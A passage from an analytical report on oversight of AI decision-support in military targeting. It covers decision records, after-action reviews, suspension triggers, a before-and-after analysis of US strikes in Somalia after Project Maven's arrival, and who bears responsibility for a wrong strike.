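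The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding one, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes France as seeking a mixture of binding and voluntary rules. Some delegates argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Officials at the REAIM summit gave a more strategic reason, that a state that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that don't. China took a mixed position. It declined the voluntary REAIM text but supported, or was at least open to, a new protocol in Geneva.

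Voluntary standards are practical for decision support because military testers can agree on how to plant errors or count independent trials without first settling what a "method of warfare" is, and they can revise the standard when the software changes. But a government can abandon a voluntary standard whenever it becomes inconvenient, and the United States, which uses such systems on the largest known scale, has declined even the REAIM principles. A treaty would be harder to abandon, although the consensus rule lets any of the 128 parties weaken it before it is adopted.

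A buyer can use its contract to make some tests binding sooner. Poland or NATO could refuse a model update until it had passed a trial with their own analysts, and could make the vendor pay for the delay. The contract would bind the vendor, but it would not stop an officer from using the approved software for an untested task.

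## Records, after-action review and suspension

During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven picked out a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. One of them, Barakat, lost his right arm in the attack, and his two friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book, so for seven years outsiders investigating the attack had no reason to ask what the software had shown.

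### What a record must contain

A useful record lets an investigator rebuild the decision from what people could see at the time. For the vehicle at the warehouses, it might contain the following:

| What the system records | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Detector 4.2, and the target database as it stood at 01:55 |
| Output as shown | An image of the analyst's screen, with the label "launcher or truck" |
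| Confidence | Raw score of 0.83, and the 90% coverage measured in the March night test |
| Warnings and overrides | "Ammunition entry is two years old", shown at 02:16, dismissed by the analyst at 02:17 |
| Other sources | Last Thursday's image, open for three minutes; trade register not opened |
| Time spent | 11 minutes by the analyst, 4 by the commander |
| Who decided, and why | The commander refused: "Furniture lorries in the yard. Fly again at dawn." |

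Investigators can't replace the stored screen by running the software again. A language model may word its summary differently each time, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version, and the data will have changed. If someone corrects the warehouse entry after an attack, a second run will show a furniture workshop, and the commander will seem to have ignored that information.

The record should cover both refusals and approvals so that investigators can work out how often users reject correct outputs. Storing a thousand screens a day is cheap, but writing reasons takes time. At two minutes each, a thousand written reasons take 33 hours, or nearly three reviewers' 12-hour shifts.

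People may also want to change a record after a bad strike. Software can reveal such changes by adding to each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, its code and every later code no longer match. They could hide the change by recomputing those codes, so an office outside the command should keep a copy of the latest code each day. These checks can show that an entry was changed, but not whether the officer wrote the truth in the first place.

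### Why a log of approvals is not enough

A log entry such as "Target 4, approved, 02:31" looks the same whether the officer studied the file or clicked without looking. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September 2026 hearing in Washington also warned that AI outputs can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Recording the time spent helps only to identify reviews that were too short. Fifteen seconds isn't enough to check an outside source, but an officer who had the file open for fifteen minutes may have spent them on the telephone.

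A record of compliance has the same weakness. On 1 April 2018, an American strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. A Pentagon investigation, described in an Intercept article that Sahan Journal carried, acknowledged both deaths but found that the force had followed standard operating procedures. If that finding is accurate, either the procedures allow such a mistake or people can follow them without noticing one.

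A log gives better evidence of judgement when it records the analyst's answer from before the system's label appeared, a source that could have changed the decision, and a reason specific to the target. If 400 approvals carry the same sentence, officers did not write a separate reason for each one. But officers will adapt to whatever the log counts, for example by opening an image and immediately closing it. Exercises with planted errors therefore remain a better measure of how well users check the system's output, and the log is mainly useful for finding out what happened in a particular case.

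Officers will also write log entries to protect themselves if any entry could end their careers. A force could promise that reviewers who study the log to improve the system will not refer honest mistakes for discipline. The promise could not cover suspected war crimes, which states have a duty to investigate.

### What Recommendation 16 asks for

In the last of its preliminary recommendations, the ICRC asks users to conduct timely and objective after-action reviews of what they decided, on what basis and with what result. Each review should assess how reliable the system's output was in context, how users responded to it, and whether the system worked as intended. It should also assess how using the system affected civilians, civilian objects and the natural environment, and whether it made compliance with the law harder.

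The ICRC also wants a process for suspending or discontinuing a system when a review finds a problem with reliability, compliance or safety. The suspension should last until the system has been modified, re-tested and reviewed again. Under Recommendation 6, developers should support this process by re-testing whenever after-action reviews or battle damage assessments show that results fall short of expectations. Neither recommendation specifies who orders a suspension, how serious the problem must be, or whether the public learns of it.

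Looking at both the output and the user matters because the remedy differs:

| | User accepted the output | User rejected the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output was right | Nothing to repair, though the user may have been lucky | Find out why the user distrusted it |
| Output was wrong | Repair the system and find out why the user missed the error | Repair the system, even though nobody was harmed |

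A force that reviews only strikes that killed civilians will miss errors in its other decisions. It should also review a random sample of ordinary cases, including refusals. Reviewers should judge some files without knowing the outcome, because a playground that looks obvious after a strike may have been only a few pale lines on the screen beforehand.

Reviews also depend on someone reporting the harm. In August 2026, an official US report accepted that strikes in Yemen the year before had killed 80 civilians at a port and 68 at a detention centre. The monitoring group Airwars had referred both incidents to the military, according to its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Neither is known to have involved an AI error. But the public acknowledgement came sixteen months after the port strike in April 2025, and a faulty targeting system could do a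 great deal of damage in that time.

### Triggers for suspension

A force that waits for a disaster before it decides what counts as a serious fault will have to decide under pressure. It could set triggers in advance. These are illustrations, and a real force would need to adjust them to its own system:

| Trigger | Immediate effect | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| A user finds a recent image that contradicts the output | The target comes off the list | Any user |
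| Credible evidence emerges that an AI-supported strike hit a school or clinic | The force stops using the system to propose fixed buildings | A senior officer outside the operation |
| A monthly audit of 400 random decisions finds seven or more wrong approvals | The force suspends that function everywhere | A central testing authority |
| A detention score turns out to mix two people's records | Boards stop using the score and rehear every case that relied on it | The head of the review boards |

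The number seven in the third row comes from a calculation. Suppose tests before use found wrong approvals in 0.5% of decisions. An audit of 400 decisions should then find m = 2 on average. The chance of finding at least k is roughly

1 − Σ e^(−m) × mⁱ / i!

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1. For k = 7 the chance is about 0.5%, so a false alarm would be rare. If the real rate has risen to 2%, m is 8, and the audit has a 69% chance of triggering a suspension in the first month and a 90% chance within two. That is slow. At 1,000 decisions a day, a rate of 2% produces about 600 wrong approvals in a month, which is why the force also needs triggers that a single grave event can set off.

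Many people should be able to suspend the system, but restarting it should require approval from an officer who depends on neither the commander nor the supplier. A commander in the middle of a campaign wants the system back, and the supplier wants to be paid. The officer should have the results of the re-test and the new legal review before approving the restart.

The scope of a suspension has to match the fault. If the error is in a database, switching off one program achieves little while others use the same entries. In detention, a suspension also has to cover past decisions because, unlike a strike, a detention based on a faulty score can still be ended.

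Suspension can also harm civilians if the fallback is worse. In the trial example with 400 files, analysts wrongly approved slightly fewer civilian objects without the system, so going back to the old method would have helped a little. If they had wrongly approved more without it, going back would have done harm. A force can avoid this by attacking fewer targets while it repairs the system and by keeping enough trained staff to work without it; otherwise commanders will treat suspension as impossible.

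### The missing stop rule in the United States

Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, that the United States has no rule making such a suspension automatic. He borrows the "error budget" from software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has understood and fixed the problem. He wants Congress to require that credible evidence of grave civilian harm trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role.

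American commanders can already stop using a tool whenever they choose. Customary law also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target isn't military, but that duty covers only the attack in question. It doesn't require anyone to check whether the same software has mislabelled upcoming targets. Within a week of the Minab strike, the military's first assessments pointed to American responsibility. Under Hudson's rule, a pause could have begun then, about a month before the heavy bombing ended.

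The practical objection to suspension is that it could stop too much. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If so, suspending it altogether would have halted most of the campaign, which no administration would easily accept. His phrase "comparable missions" makes the rule more workable, since the military could have paused strikes on fixed sites in towns while continuing to strike missile launchers in the desert. An enemy might also invent a massacre to trigger a pause. A short provisional pause, followed by a check of satellite images and independent witness accounts, would limit what the enemy gains.

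Hudson's rule would also require investigators to establish quickly whether AI supported the strike, and without the records described above they can't.

Congress has considered less demanding rules. The House defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Hudson calls this a start, but it includes no automatic pause. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in Congress's proposals. None of these proposals had become law by October. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*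 reports that the House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Democrats blocked the Senate version to protest against the war with Iran.

### The Somalia analysis

The most direct attempt to find out whether AI targeting changed civilian harm in the field is the before-and-after comparison of Somalia that Shabibi published in November 2026. He takes the date of Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase, December 2017, from Manson's reporting, and the strikes from Airwars' records. The figures below follow the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except the deaths per strike, which follow from the first two rows:

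| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by a factor of 1.3. The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but also with a decision to bomb more.

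The rise in risk per strike may be due to chance. The risk went from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If it had stayed the same throughout, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than one time in four. Deaths per strike is an even noisier measure, because a single strike on a full house can move the average.

The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that under President Obama, they could generally attack suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if they judged them a threat to the United States. After the designation, they could kill anyone they considered a member,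 with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

These changes began nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. The surge in bombing had also begun by then. Purkiss (2018), in a Bureau of Investigative Journalism article archived by Airwars, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the year before.

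Outsiders also disagree on the counts. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat found 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 but classed only 14 of them as "US supported". The Bureau's tally for 2018, given in Airwars' *Somalia*, is between 2 and 16 civilian deaths from all US attacks, which is low compared with Airwars' minimum of 79 for about two years. In early 2020, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) acknowledged only two civilian deaths from its whole campaign in Somalia, the woman and child near El Buur, according to The Intercept (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that when Amnesty International documented others, an official replied that its conclusions were "incorrect". If witnesses and journalists paid more attention after the bombing increased, the recorded toll per strike could rise even though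 the real one did not.

Shabibi claims only that there is no evidence of the benefits Maven's advocates describe, not that Maven caused the deaths. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but this general assurance doesn't answer a question about Somalia in 2018. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models were first trained on footage from there.

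To estimate Maven's effect, researchers would need a list of every strike that shows whether the software contributed, which version, which rules applied and who approved. They would also need one method for investigating harm throughout. Ideally, Maven would have reached some units months before others that worked under the same rules. The effect would then be

(change in units with Maven) − (change in units without it)

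If harm per strike rose from 0.40 to 0.52 in units with Maven and from 0.40 to 0.50 in units without it, Maven would account for 0.02 of the 0.12 increase and something else for the other 0.10. This holds only if harm per strike would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Maven, which is more plausible if the military chose at random which units got the software first.

The sample would also have to be larger. A simple comparison needs about 600 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share that harm civilians. Airwars had 217 strikes in total. The US military could assemble far more from Iran alone, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it is releasing less data on civilian harm. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty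 estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose a missile hits the warehouse, which is actually a furniture workshop, and kills six people. The commander blames the analyst's file. The analyst says they expected the software to flag old entries. The supplier says the government owns the data, much as Palantir did after Minab, and the government says a human approved the strike. All four statements can be true without clearing anyone, because several parties can each be responsible for a different failure.

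| | Answers for | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Attacking on the information reasonably available | Screen as shown, dismissed warnings, written reason |
| Analyst | An honest and careful assessment | First answer, sources opened, objections raised |
| State | Its forces' conduct, and the staff, rules and systems it gave them | Test results, number of reviewers, orders about pace |
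| Supplier | Delivering what the contract promised and disclosing known faults | Version history, fault reports, training material |

A commander can't pass his legal duties to software or to a company, but he can reasonably rely on his staff for some facts. If his screen hid the age of the entry, the people who designed or accepted the screen are mainly at fault. If it showed the age and he dismissed the warning for 300 targets at once, he is mainly at fault. If an analyst had disputed the entry and the objection never reached him, investigators should ask who left the two databases unconnected.

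Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. It can't avoid this responsibility by proving that the supplier was careless, though it may recover money from the supplier afterwards.

It is harder for victims to hold suppliers liable. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects military contractors from many claims about faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how courts would apply this to software that changes every few months, but the warning requirement gives suppliers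 a reason to put their warnings in writing.

A contract can settle much of the rest in advance. It could name the party that must check the age of the data, and require the screen to show whether anyone has done so. It could oblige the supplier to report known faults within a day, keep every version of the system that supported an attack, and give authorised investigators access to those versions without claiming trade secrecy. It should also let the buyer suspend the system without a penalty. A court or an inquiry would still have to decide whether the commander's reliance on the file was reasonable.

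People harmed by a strike are not parties to the contract and can't see the log, but an independent claims office could search it for them by place and time. Someone like Barakat would then need to show where he was and when, and the office could find out whether software had picked out his car.
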